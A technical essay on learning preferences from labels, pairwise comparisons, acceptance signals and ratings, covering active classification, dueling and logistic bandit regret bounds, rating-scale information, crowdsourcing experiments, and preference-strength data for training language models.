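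### "Did you like it?" and "which did you like more?"

*Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) compares two kinds of question. In its example, a service that wants to know which restaurants a customer likes can ask whether she liked a particular one (a label query) or which of two she liked more (a comparison query).

In this model, each item has numerical features, and a linear score f determines how much the person likes it. The person likes every item with a score of zero or more. With one feature, a threshold separates the liked items from the rest, and about log₂ n + 2 label queries are enough to classify all n items without any comparisons. With two features, the items are points in a plane, and a straight line separates the liked ones from the rest.

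The second feature makes label queries very inefficient in the worst case. If the points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others, so the person might like only that item. A "no" then rules out only the item asked about, as with the narrow tolerance. Comparisons help because they show the direction in which the person's liking increases.

The algorithm by Kane and colleagues uses both kinds of question, in rounds:

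1. Draw 30 items at random from those still undecided, and ask whether the person likes each one.
2. Use at most 30 comparisons to find the least liked of the liked items, q, and the least disliked of the others, v.
3. Draw the outline of the liked items, the shape a rubber band would make around them. Let p and r be the neighbours of q on that outline, and mark the wedge that has its tip at q and sides running through p and r.
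4. Record every item inside the wedge as liked. Do the same around v for the disliked items, and start again with whatever remains.

Step 4 never makes a mistake if the answers are correct. The person likes p and r at least as much as q, so moving from q in the direction of either cannot lower the score. Any point in the wedge can be reached from q by combining such moves, so it scores at least as high as q, which the person likes.

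Each round has at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining items. The expected number of questions is therefore O(log n), meaning it grows no faster than a multiple of log n. For a million items, that is at most about 2,400 questions (20 halvings, two rounds for each, 60 questions per round), where label queries alone might need a million. For a thousand items, the same calculation gives 1,200, which is worse than asking about each item. The guarantee is meant for large collections, though few people would answer 2,400 questions.

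### When comparisons do not help

With three or more features, the result fails in the worst case. Kane and colleagues construct n points in three dimensions where the person likes either none or exactly one, and comparisons among the other points come out the same whichever one it is. Each question involves at most two points and reveals nothing about the rest, so the learner needs at least n/2 questions.

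They attribute the difference to what they call the inference dimension. This is the smallest k for which every set of k items includes at least one where the answers about the others settle whether the person likes it. It is 3 for a threshold, 5 for a line in the plane, and infinite for three features. When it is finite, O(k log k · log n) questions are enough.

Two conditions make it finite again. The first is that each item has a short description. If B bits are enough to write down an item's features, the number of questions grows roughly as B log n. The points in the counterexample have coordinates that grow exponentially, which few real products have. The second condition is a margin, meaning that no item lies too close to the boundary. With d features, a largest distance ρ from the origin and a margin γ, the number of questions grows roughly as d · log(ρ/γ) · log n. This still depends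 on d, even when the margin is large. Another construction has a wide margin but as many features as items, and comparisons again save almost no questions.

These worst cases are contrived. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, prove that comparisons restore the logarithmic count in any number of dimensions when items are drawn from well-behaved distributions, such as a bell curve, but the learner has to choose the comparisons. The advantage largely disappears if the learner receives comparisons of random items, or if it can choose its questions but ask only for labels. All these guarantees assume correct answers, though *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) extends some of them to people who get a limited share of answers wrong.

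### Who chooses the questions

Kane and colleagues assume a fixed collection, such as the restaurants in a city, but a solver that designs brackets can invent new ones. *Point Location and Active Learning* (2020) proves that a learner allowed to ask about any point can find a boundary in d dimensions from yes-or-no labels alone, with roughly d log n questions, which is nearly optimal. The hard case on the circle disappears because the learner can ask about points between the given ones. Much of the advantage of comparisons in that setting therefore comes from the fixed collection, and a solver that can propose anything could learn such a boundary quickly from acceptance signals.

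That freedom has practical limits. Kane and colleagues cite experiments from 1992 in which learning went badly when people had to label arbitrary invented examples, possibly because many made no sense to them. A solver is also limited in the questions it can ask if all its proposals have to work as brackets.

Prior knowledge can replace invented examples. In *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025) suppose that the learner knows D directions in which the person's liking might increase, for instance because the person cares about only one of D features. The learner can then determine the labels of all n items in a fixed collection by asking for a number of labels proportional to D + log n.

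The advantage of comparisons over acceptance signals thus depends on the shape of the acceptable set and on who may choose the questions. A developer of a restricted solver has little influence over the shape of the set but a good deal over who chooses the questions. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, show that when a person ranks n items by their distance from a hidden ideal in d dimensions, a learner that chooses its comparisons can recover the whole ranking with slightly more than d log n of them on average. If the comparisons are random, the learner needs almost every pair, and 1,024 items make 523,776 pairs.

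### What comparisons leave out

Adding the same amount to every option's worth, λ, changes none of the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone models. Comparisons can therefore show how far apart two options are in worth but not whether either is good, since one may come out ahead when both are unattractive. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Bockenholt, 2004) describes this as a failure to recover the origin of the scale.

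On the line of sixteen designs, the winner of the comparison is usually a design the engineer would discard. Under the strict rule, an engineer would use design 8 or design 9 only if their ideal lies between 7 and 10, so they would discard the winner in the other twelve cases. Even after four comparisons have located the ideal exactly, the solver does not know how far from it a usable design may be. If an engineer prefers the cheaper of any two designs, comparisons reveal nothing about their cost limit, because their answers are the same whatever the limit is. Ten acceptance signals would find that limit among 1,024 positions.

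Interfaces sometimes add "neither" as a third answer, which makes the response depend on the private standard again. For designs 8 and 9, "neither" is the most likely answer, and the three-way response carries 1.06 bits. If the engineer first says which design is better and then whether they would use it, the two answers together carry 1.81 bits.

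## Comparisons and acceptance in bandit theory

The counts so far include no loss from asking a question except the time it takes to answer. But a solver in use is also serving the client with each output it shows, and a proposal whose response would reveal a lot about the client may be a poor bracket. Bandit theory studies learners in this position. It is named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler facing a row of them wants to find the one that pays best while losing little on the others. Researchers have worked out how much a learner must lose when it sees acceptances and how much when it sees comparisons, which gives a second way to compare the two kinds of feedback.

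### Learning from acceptances

In the simplest version, the client accepts each option k, out of K options, with a fixed probability μₖ that the learner does not know. In each round the learner proposes one option and sees whether the client accepts it. *Regret* is the total loss from not proposing the best option every time. If a client would accept the best bracket 90 percent of the time and another 70 percent of the time, each proposal of the other bracket adds 0.2 of an acceptance to the regret.

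A standard method called UCB (for upper confidence bound) gives each option an optimistic score and proposes the option with the highest one. The score is the option's acceptance rate so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries that option more often. Write Δₖ for the gap μ₁ − μₖ between the best option and option k. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, show that the expected regret of UCB after T rounds is of order

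Σ log T / Δₖ

where the sum runs over the inferior options. The learner needs roughly log T / Δ² trials to be confident that an option is worse by Δ, and each trial costs Δ.

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no method can do much better if it has to work on every problem of this kind. In the long run it must propose each inferior option about log T / kl(μₖ, μ₁) times, where the logarithm is natural and

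kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This quantity is the average evidence from one response that the acceptance probability is p rather than q. When the gaps can be arbitrarily small, log T / Δ no longer limits the regret, and the worst-case regret grows as √(KT). *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) derives the √(KT) lower bound from information theory.

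### Duels and the preference matrix

In a *dueling bandit* problem, the learner repeatedly shows two options and sees only which one won. The learner doesn't know the preference matrix, a table whose entry pᵢⱼ is the probability that option i beats option j. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, use a preference matrix for six methods of ranking search results in an archive of scientific papers. The best method beats the others only 54 to 61 percent of the time.

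That method is a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. If each option has a single worth, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the option with the highest worth is the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner can also exist when the other options have no consistent order. In a made-up example from Komiyama and colleagues, option 1 beats each of the three others 60 percent of the time, while 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each 90 percent of the time. A learner can rule out option 2 sooner by comparing it with option 4 than with the winner, because a 90 percent win rate takes far fewer comparisons to establish than a 60 percent one.

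The Condorcet winner may not have the best average record. Suppose A beats B and C 51 percent of the time, and B beats C 99 percent of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but against a random opponent it wins only 51 percent of its duels, while B wins 74 percent. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, argue for seeking A, since people who see both would choose it more often. Finding B needs no special theory, because a learner can pair each option with a random opponent, treat a win as an acceptance and run an ordinary bandit algorithm.

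When the learner shows options i and j, the usual regret for that round is

(p₁ᵢ − ½ + p₁ⱼ − ½) / 2

which is the average advantage that the winner, option 1, has over the two. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, describe two alternatives. Strong regret counts only the worse of the two options, and weak regret only the better one. Weak regret suits an engineer who receives two drafts and needs just one that works. Average regret is zero only when the learner shows the winner against itself, which reveals nothing.

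### A dueling algorithm, step by step

The algorithm by Zoghi and colleagues, RUCB, applies the optimism of UCB to pairs. It keeps a table of wins and repeats four steps:

1. For every pair, compute an optimistic estimate uᵢⱼ of the chance that i beats j: the share of their duels that i has won, plus √(α ln t / n). Here t is the round, n is the number of duels between the two, and α is a constant above ½.
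2. List the options that could still be the winner, meaning those with uᵢⱼ of at least ½ against every opponent. Pick one of them at random as the champion c. (If the list is empty, pick any option.)
3. Choose as opponent the option with the highest optimistic chance of beating c. The champion itself is a candidate, with a chance of exactly ½.
4. Show the two options and record which one wins.

Suppose α = 0.6 and the learner has held 200 duels among three designs. A has won 63 of 90 against B and 36 of 60 against C, while B and C have each won 25 of their 50. The optimistic estimate for B against A is 0.30 + 0.19 = 0.49, which is below ½, so B cannot be the champion. The estimate for C against A is 0.40 + 0.23 = 0.63, which is above ½, so C can still be the champion. The algorithm shows A and C whichever of them it picks as champion, because the other is then the strongest challenger. B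 may return later, because its bonus grows slowly while it isn't shown. The learner shows A against itself, which in practice means showing A alone, only after the estimates for both B and C against A have fallen below ½.

Zoghi and colleagues prove that RUCB's regret grows as log t at every point in time, assuming only that a Condorcet winner exists. Earlier methods had to be given the number of rounds in advance.

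*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, a 2026 paper that treats finding the best option and limiting regret as one problem, includes a knockout tournament. The tournament pairs up the options and compares each pair in repeated duels until one option's share of wins differs from one half by more than a safety margin, which shrinks as the number of duels grows. The winners go through to the next round. With a 5 percent allowance for error, a single match stops after about 34 duels if one option wins 90 percent of them, but after about 860 if it wins 60 percent.

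Komiyama and colleagues show that a learner must compare each inferior option i with options that beat it, about log T / kl(pᵢⱼ, ½) times if it uses a single opponent j. Their algorithm was the first to match the resulting lower bound on regret, including the constant, as T grows. The regret is again generally of order Σ log T / Δₖ, where Δₖ is now p₁ₖ − ½. The algorithm in Saha and Gaillard's *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) achieves this order without the extra terms that made earlier bounds much worse when there were many options or small gaps. It also keeps regret to order √(KT) when preferences change from round to round in the way that is worst for the learner.

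### Turning duels into an ordinary bandit problem

The bounds for duels and acceptances look alike because an algorithm for one problem can often solve the other. Ailon and colleagues assume that each option has a worth between 0 and 1 and that the chance of winning follows a linear rule:

P(y beats x) = (1 + worth of y − worth of x) / 2

A duel can be treated as a game between two players, one choosing the left-hand option and the other the right-hand option, each trying to win. If the left-hand player's way of choosing never changes, the right-hand player faces an ordinary bandit problem, in which each option has a fixed chance of winning and the best option has the highest. The gaps between these chances are half as large as the gaps in worth, which worsens performance by only a constant factor.

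Ailon and colleagues turn this into three algorithms:

- **Doubler** divides time into periods, each twice as long as the one before. Within a period, the left-hand options come from a fixed list of what the right-hand player chose in the previous period. If the ordinary algorithm's regret grows as a power of log T, Doubler multiplies it by about log T. If it grows as a power of T, the cost is only a constant factor.
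- **MultiSBM** runs K copies of an ordinary algorithm, one for each possible left-hand option, and moves each right-hand choice to the left in the next round. The more often the best option appears on the left, the faster the copy assigned to it learns. For large T, the regret has the same order as that of UCB, including its dependence on the gaps.
- **Sparring** lets two ordinary algorithms play against each other and tells each whether it won. Ailon and colleagues could not prove a bound for it, because each algorithm changes the other's environment as it learns. It had the lowest regret in all their simulations, which ran for up to 32,000 rounds.

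Saha and Gaillard later gave a proof for a scheme like Sparring. Exactly one of the two players loses each duel. If each had instead played the Condorcet winner against the other's actual choice, their combined expected losses would have been lower by twice the regret of that round. The regret of the duels is therefore half the sum of the two players' regrets. The proof requires ordinary algorithms that can cope with an opponent who adapts. It works for any preference matrix with a Condorcet winner, so it doesn't need the linear rule.

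Ailon and colleagues also reverse the reduction, using a dueling algorithm to solve an ordinary bandit problem. When the algorithm calls for a duel, the learner can propose the two options separately. If the client accepts only one, that option wins, and if the client accepts or discards both, a coin toss decides. With acceptance probability as the worth, this reproduces the linear rule exactly. The two proposals together incur twice the pair's average regret, so the lower bounds for ordinary bandits also hold for duels, up to a factor of two. A comparison that follows the linear rule cannot reveal more than two independent acceptance signals about the same outputs, since the learner can produce the comparison from those signals and a coin toss.

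The reductions also work when each option is described by d numbers and its worth is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. An ordinary learner can then keep its regret to about d√T, ignoring logarithms, even with infinitely many options, because each response also gives information about similar options. Doubler achieves the same order of regret from duels. If the options form a shape with flat sides and one corner is clearly best, an ordinary learner's regret grows only as a power of log T, and learning from duels adds one more factor of log T.

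The equivalence fails when a task depends on the absolute level of worth, which comparisons leave undetermined. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) considers a new system that replaces a trusted one. Counting the better option in each pair it shows, the new system's total worth must never fall far below what the trusted system would have achieved. Safe algorithms for ordinary bandits check this by adding up estimated rewards, but Deb and colleagues prove that the same check applied to duels can make regret grow in proportion to T. They instead judge each option by its chance of beating the best one available, which depends only on differences in worth. When the safety margin runs out, their algorithm for linear worth pairs the trusted option with whichever promising option would make the comparison most informative. They also cite their earlier finding that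 duels under a limited budget can't be learned well without further assumptions about the budget.

### Comparing options that are all good

When a solver does its job well, a client's decision to accept or discard an output can reveal much less than a comparison, a difference the linear rule does not capture. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability p of acceptance is a logistic function of the output's worth relative to the alternative, with slope p(1 − p), which is also the Fisher information of one response. It equals 0.25 when the client accepts half of all outputs, 0.05 at 95 percent and 0.01 at 99 percent. Estimating the worth of an output with a standard error of 0.5 would take 16 responses at 50 percent acceptance, 84 at 95 percent and 404 at 99 percent. The same formula applies to a comparison, but p is then the chance that one output beats the other, which stays close to 0.5 for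 two excellent outputs of similar worth, even though the client would very likely accept either.

The lower bounds allow a direct count. Suppose T is 10,000, the same Boltzmann rule governs both kinds of feedback, and the learner has to rule out one rival to the best design:

| Acceptance of the best design and its rival | Proposals of the rival needed | Duels between the two needed |
|---|---|---|
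| 50% and 40% | 457 | 457 |
| 95% and 90% | 446 | 141 |
| 99% and 98% | 2,353 | 158 |

When the client accepts the best design half the time, acceptance signals and comparisons are equally informative about the rival design. When the client accepts the best design 99 percent of the time, the learner needs about fifteen times as many acceptance signals as comparisons. Acceptance signals are similarly less informative than comparisons when the client discards nearly everything.

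In *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) study a learner that receives both a yes-or-no reward and a duel in every round. They prove that the evidence the two kinds of feedback provide against an inferior option adds up, so a system that collects both can rule the option out sooner. To keep regret low, however, the learner should examine each option with whichever kind adds less regret for that option. If one kind adds no regret, the learner can explore with it alone, and regret stops growing with T.

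Acceptances and comparisons also differ once the learner has found the best option. A dueling learner then shows only that option and receives no further information. A learner that sees acceptances still gets a little information each time it proposes its best option, and these responses continue until the client stops working with it or the designer stops them.

### The constant in logistic bandits

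A *logistic bandit* combines features with the Boltzmann rule. The client accepts an option x with probability μ(x·θ), where x·θ is the weighted sum of its features and μ is the logistic function. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, describe the difficulty with a constant:

κ = the largest value of 1/μ′(x·θ)

taken over all the options and all the weights the learner considers possible. Since the slope μ′ is p(1 − p), κ is one over the Fisher information of the least informative response. It is at least 4 and grows exponentially with the range of worth. Faury and colleagues give online advertising as an example, where people click on perhaps one advertisement in a thousand and κ is about 1,000.

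The first regret bound for this problem, from 2010, was of order κ·d√T, so a κ of 1,000 multiplied the bound by 1,000. Faury and colleagues reduced it to d√T + κd², ignoring logarithms, which leaves κ only in a term that hardly grows with T. They point out that where the curve is flat, θ is hard to estimate but mistakes also add little regret.

Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, found that flatness can reduce regret. Let κ* be the value of 1/μ′ at the best option. After an early phase, their algorithm has regret of order d√(T/κ*), and they prove a matching lower bound for options that lie on a sphere. A flatter curve makes errors in estimated worth larger by a factor of √κ*, but each unit of error adds only 1/κ* as much regret. If a client accepts the best option 99 percent of the time, the bound is about a fifth of what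 it would be at 50 percent. The early phase can still be long when clients are nearly certain to discard many of the options, because the learner may keep trying those options and learn almost nothing from each discard.

The same constant, κ, appears in duels when the chance of winning follows the Bradley–Terry model. Deb and colleagues prove a bound of order κ·d√T, plus a term for safety that does not grow with T. The most lopsided pair the learner could show determines their κ. Late in learning, most duels are between good options and close to even, so the typical comparison is much more informative than one between that pair.

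| Setting | Order of regret | Main assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| K options, acceptances | Σ log T / Δₖ | Fixed acceptance probabilities | Ailon and colleagues |
| K options, duels | Σ log T / Δₖ | Fixed preferences, Condorcet winner | Saha and Gaillard |
| K options, duels, worst case | √(KT) | None on how preferences change | Saha and Gaillard |
| d features, ordinary rewards or duels | d√T | Worth linear in the features; linear rule for duels | Ailon and colleagues |
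| d features, logistic acceptances | d√(T/κ*), after an early phase | Known limit on the size of θ | Abeille and colleagues |
| d features, logistic duels | κ·d√T | Bradley–Terry, known limit on differences in worth | Deb and colleagues |

The rows for d features leave out logarithms. Regret is measured in lost acceptances for ordinary and logistic bandits, in lost chances of winning for duels in the work of Saha and Gaillard, and in lost worth in the two remaining cases, so regrets of the same order can mean different losses to the client.

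### Regret is a poor measure of what a learner knows

A regret bound does not measure how much a restricted solver has learned about its client. In the earlier example, the engineer has a hidden cost limit that is equally likely to lie at any of sixteen positions. If regret depends only on whether the engineer accepts, a solver that always proposes design 1, the cheapest, has no regret because that design is within every possible limit, but it learns nothing. A solver that runs a binary search learns all 4 bits in four proposals, of which the engineer discards two on average.

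A learner with low regret can also have large gaps in its estimate of θ, even after a long period of learning. In the lower-bound proof by Abeille and colleagues, a successful learner spends most of its time near the best option, and its estimate of θ remains poor in the d − 1 directions at right angles to that option. In the bracket example, the solver would be able to propose a good design but could predict little about how the engineer would judge very different ones. To estimate θ well, a learner has to show those other designs, which increases the client's regret.

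Shufaro and colleagues found a firmer link between bits and regret, but only for information about which option is best. With K options, a learner that can gather at most R bits of this information has worst-case regret at least of order √(KT · log K / R), and with no information its worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. They tested three algorithms on a problem with eight options, where the best succeeded 55 percent of the time and the others 45 percent, and the algorithms that gathered information faster had lower regret. But R cannot exceed log₂ K, which is 3 bits for eight options, while θ can also include the engineer's tolerance, second choices and reasons. A solver could learn a great deal about these without changing the bound. The bound is also for the hardest starting beliefs, so it does not rule out low regret with few bits on an easy problem, such as the one with the cost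 limit.

The evidence in the logarithmic bounds also differs from the number of bits learned. With six options and T = 10,000, a learner that does well on every problem needs about 13 bits of evidence against each of the five inferior options, but learning which of the six is best provides at most 2.6 bits. The rest of the evidence makes the learner more certain of an answer it has nearly settled, because over 10,000 rounds even a small chance of having picked the wrong option would lose a lot of reward on average.

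## What one rating reveals

A rating can carry more than 1 bit because the person has more than two answers to choose from. A rating on a scale with k points can carry at most log₂ k bits, which is 2.3 bits for five points, 3.3 for ten and 6.6 for a hundred.

In the bracket example, a five-point rating can come very close to its ceiling. Suppose the solver shows design 1, at the cheap end of the line, and the engineer scores it by its distance from their ideal. They give it a 5 if it is at most two steps away, a 4 for three to five steps, a 3 for six to eight, a 2 for nine to eleven and a 1 for anything further. Three of the sixteen ideals lead to each score from 5 down to 2, and four lead to a 1, so the rating yields

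4 × (3/16) × 2.42 + (4/16) × 2 ≈ 2.31 bits

Using or discarding the same design would yield 0.54 bits. Design 8 is the better proposal for a solver that is told only whether a design is used or discarded, but its rating reveals less, 1.58 bits, because ideals on both sides of it lead to the same score and none is far enough away to give it a score below 3.

### Limits on absolute judgement

These figures assume that the engineer never misplaces a design on the scale. In the early 1950s, psychologists measured how well people can place simple sensations on a scale without anything to compare them to. In one experiment, listeners heard a single tone and had to identify it from a known set. They never confused tones in sets of two or three, but made frequent mistakes with five or more. Identifying one of fourteen tones takes 3.8 bits, but the listeners' answers conveyed only about 2.5, as if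 they could reliably identify just six pitches. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for saltiness and about 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line. People who could give the pointer's position as any number from 0 to 100 conveyed no more information than people who had only one possible answer for each position used.

If opinions of brackets behave like judgements of tones, a hundred-point scale would reveal little more than a seven-point one. Rating each quality separately would help more. When experimenters varied six properties of a tone and asked for a rating of each, the answers conveyed 7.2 bits in total. Scoring a bracket's cost, weight and finish separately would probably reveal more than a single overall score, but less than three times as much.

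Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, credit a 1956 article by George Miller with the idea that people can distinguish seven categories, plus or minus two. The later studies they review reached different conclusions. One recommends more than twenty categories, another found little gain beyond seven, and a third concluded that two or three may be enough. In their own study, 149 people rated the service in a shop or restaurant on ten scales with 2 to 11 points and one with 101, and 129 of them did so again one to three weeks later. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.88 for the two-point scale, peaked at 0.94 for eight and nine points, and fell to 0.90 for 101 points. Each person used all eleven scales in one questionnaire, so an answer on one scale may have influenced the next, which would make the scales look more alike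 than they are.

In *How Many Bits Per Rating*, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) used real ratings to estimate how many bits one rating reveals about a person's preference. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so they used pairs of ratings that the same person gave the same item at different times. They assumed that the two ratings are related only through the preference behind both. The second rating then can't reveal more about the first than the preference does (the data processing inequality), so the mutual information between the two ratings is a lower bound on what one rating reveals about the preference. This bound was 0.42 bits on a two-point scale, 0.83 on a six-point scale and 0.81 on a ten-point scale.

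The ten-point scale revealed about twice as much as the two-point scale, although it could in principle reveal more than three times as much. The two-point figure also roughly indicates how much accepting or discarding an output reveals. Some of the agreement between the two ratings presumably came from items that nearly everybody likes, so the information about the person would be smaller in all three cases. The bound also fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it.

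Finer scales take longer to use, but the difference seems small. Kluver and colleagues estimate 0.11 bits per second for a two-point scale and 0.19 for a ten-point scale, which implies about 3.9 and 4.3 seconds per rating. A finer scale may still yield less information overall if it makes people less willing to answer. *The Effect of Feedback Granularity on Recommender Systems Performance* (2022) finds that in most cases even a small drop in the number of ratings matters more than how fine the scale is. Acceptance signals have an advantage here because the engineer produces one for every proposal without answering a question.

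More points on a rating scale can even make results worse. *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2016) models people who hold an opinion out of 100 and report it on a shorter scale, and finds cases where the scale with fewer options does better.

### Slips, shifting standards and crowding

Small mistakes can remove more than half of the information in a rating. Suppose the engineer's score for design 1 is one point too high a quarter of the time and one point too low another quarter of the time, except that it cannot leave the scale. The rating then gives 1.1 bits about the ideal, down from 2.31.

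A person's standards also differ from other people's and change over time. If the engineer has an even chance of being in a strict mood, which lowers every score above 1 by a point, and the solver can't tell, the rating yields 1.5 bits about the ideal and 2.2 bits about the ideal and the mood together. Much of the information that seems lost is about another aspect of the person, as it is when the engineer's tolerance for imperfect designs is unknown. But a mood soon passes, so information about it is useful to the solver for less time and matters less to a designer who wants to restrict what the solver learns.

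A rating reveals less when scores crowd at one end of the scale, even if people score perfectly. Suppose a good solver's next design has an 80 percent chance of getting a 5, a 15 percent chance of a 4 and a 5 percent chance of a 3. The most a rating can reveal on average falls from 2.3 bits to 0.88, and 0.72 of those bits come from whether the design gets a 5. A crowded five-point scale is therefore close to a yes-or-no question with a strict threshold. A comparison would avoid the crowding, as it does when a client accepts nearly every output.

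### Scores against direct comparisons

A learner can work out from the scores of two outputs which one a person prefers, so scores seem to contain everything that a comparison does, plus the size of the difference. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this with seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 people, each randomly assigned to one of two versions of the same task. In one version people entered a number for each item, and in the other they saw items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number.

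The tasks were to judge:

- what fraction of a box a circle fills (25 questions)
- the ages of ten people in photographs
- the distances between sixteen pairs of American cities
- the number of spelling mistakes in eight paragraphs
- the pitch of ten piano notes
- the quality of ten advertising taglines for a product
- the relevance of twenty image-search results for "Internet"

Shah and colleagues turned the scores into orderings by comparing each person's answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error. They knew the right answers for the first five tasks. Taglines and search results had no right answers, so "error" there means how often people disagreed with one another. A year later, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues published a revised table in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). Each cell below gives the figure for direct comparisons first, then the figure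 for scores. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, 2015 | Seconds, 2014 | Seconds, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 / 181 | 98 / 181 |
| Ages | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 / 70 | 31 / 70 |
| City distances | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 / 305 | 84 / 144 |
| Spelling | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 144 / 525 | 316 / 525 |
| Piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 / 134 | 66 / 134 |
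| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 / 342 | 251 / 342 |
| Search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 / 185 | 105 / 185 |

In the 2014 table, comparisons are faster and more accurate than scores in all seven tasks. The gap is largest for city distances, where comparisons have 17 percent errors and take 84 seconds, against 46 percent and 305 seconds for scores. In the revised table, the difference in errors for city distances nearly disappears, and scores are slightly more accurate for taglines. Comparisons still take less time in every task.

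If people compared two items by scoring each and subtracting, the data processing inequality would guarantee that scores do at least as well as comparisons, because the comparison would contain no information that the scores lack. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't work this way. Someone can see that one circle is larger than another without estimating either area, so the comparison avoids the errors of putting a number on each. The inequality still holds for the person's full impression of the two items, but neither the scores nor the comparison conveys all of that impression.

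The evidence is weaker for learning people's tastes than it looks in the table. Five of the tasks are about facts. In the other two, people may disagree because their tastes differ, so their disagreement doesn't measure how reliably one person reports their own tastes.

### When noise decides

Fewer errors per answer don't settle which method gives better estimates, since a comparison still carries at most 1 bit. Shah and colleagues therefore calculated the error that remains after many answers. Suppose there are d items and n answers, spread evenly over the items or over all pairs. A score equals the item's worth plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_c. Comparisons follow the Thurstone model, with noise σ_o in the difference between the two items. For large n, the best possible method has a worst-case average squared error per item of

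scores: d·σ_c²/n

comparisons: between 0.0008κ · d·σ_o²/n and (5/κ²) · d·σ_o²/n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) · (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), and B is the furthest that any item's worth can be from the average. Both errors grow in proportion to the number of items and shrink in proportion to the number of answers, so collecting more data never changes which method is better. That depends only on the noise in each kind of answer and the range of worth. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring the noise on a few items with known answers before choosing a method.

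The theorem doesn't settle how much less noisy comparisons have to be, because its bounds for them are too far apart. If B equals σ_o, the upper bound is more than 500 million times the lower one. The threshold is easy to find when all the items are so close in worth that every comparison has nearly even odds. As with the yes-or-no threshold on a Gaussian opinion, keeping only the sign of the difference multiplies the squared error by π/2. But each comparison gives information about two items, which halves the error. With many items the squared error is about (π/4) · d·σ_o²/n, so comparisons are more accurate than ratings if σ_o is less than about 1.13 times σ_c. When the items differ widely in worth, many comparisons have predictable answers, so σ_o has to be smaller relative to σ_c.

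Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values from real answers. For three tasks, they repeatedly drew five people from the comparison version and five from the scoring version, and scaled the estimates to run from −1 to 1. For city distances, the average squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.44 with comparisons and 0.51 with scores. For spelling, where the raw answers were about equally noisy in both versions, it was 0.36 and 0.35.

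These estimates are the same in both papers, although the raw error rates for city distances differ. The ranking of city distances estimated from scores has a correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.085 with the true ranking, which means that about 46 percent of pairs are in the wrong order. That is much closer to the raw error rate in the 2014 table than to the 20 percent in the revised one. The raw rate covers only consecutive questions, so it need not match the 46 percent exactly, but the true size of the advantage for city distances remains unclear.

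### Strength of preference

A comparison doesn't show how much better one output is, and some decisions depend on that. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two language models. The first avoids a dangerous medical error on one request, and the second has slightly better style on two others. The second model wins two comparisons to one, but if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the first is far better.

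They prove that no training method that uses only which response is better for each request can always find the most preferred model. For example, suppose one model is better on one request and a second model is better on another. Two developers could agree about which response is better in each case but disagree about which request matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so the method would have to select the same model for both, and it would be the wrong model for one of them. More comparisons of the same kind would not help.

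The strength of a preference is usually inferred from how often people choose an option, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everybody would choose the corrected version whether the error was a spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so the frequencies would suggest that the two corrections matter equally. Most data sets also compare each pair only once, so they provide no frequency to measure.

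However, their proof covers only comparisons between two responses to the same request. A developer could also ask people which of two improvements to responses on different requests they would prefer. This comparison would give direct information about the trade-off.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five people did this for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and reported that it took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing the better response. They valued replacing an error message with a full answer about data structures at 6.34, and replacing an account of the term "nuclear family" with a somewhat more informative one at 0.13. Whitfill and Slocum then modified direct preference optimization, a common method for training on comparisons, so that the model learns to match the stated amounts.

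The clearest test used pairs of models that differed on only three requests, so that people could compare the models as a whole and say which they preferred. In 401 trials, the method that used amounts as well as comparisons chose a model the person liked at least as much as the alternative 90 percent of the time, against 83 percent for the method that used comparisons alone. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92 and 33 percent.

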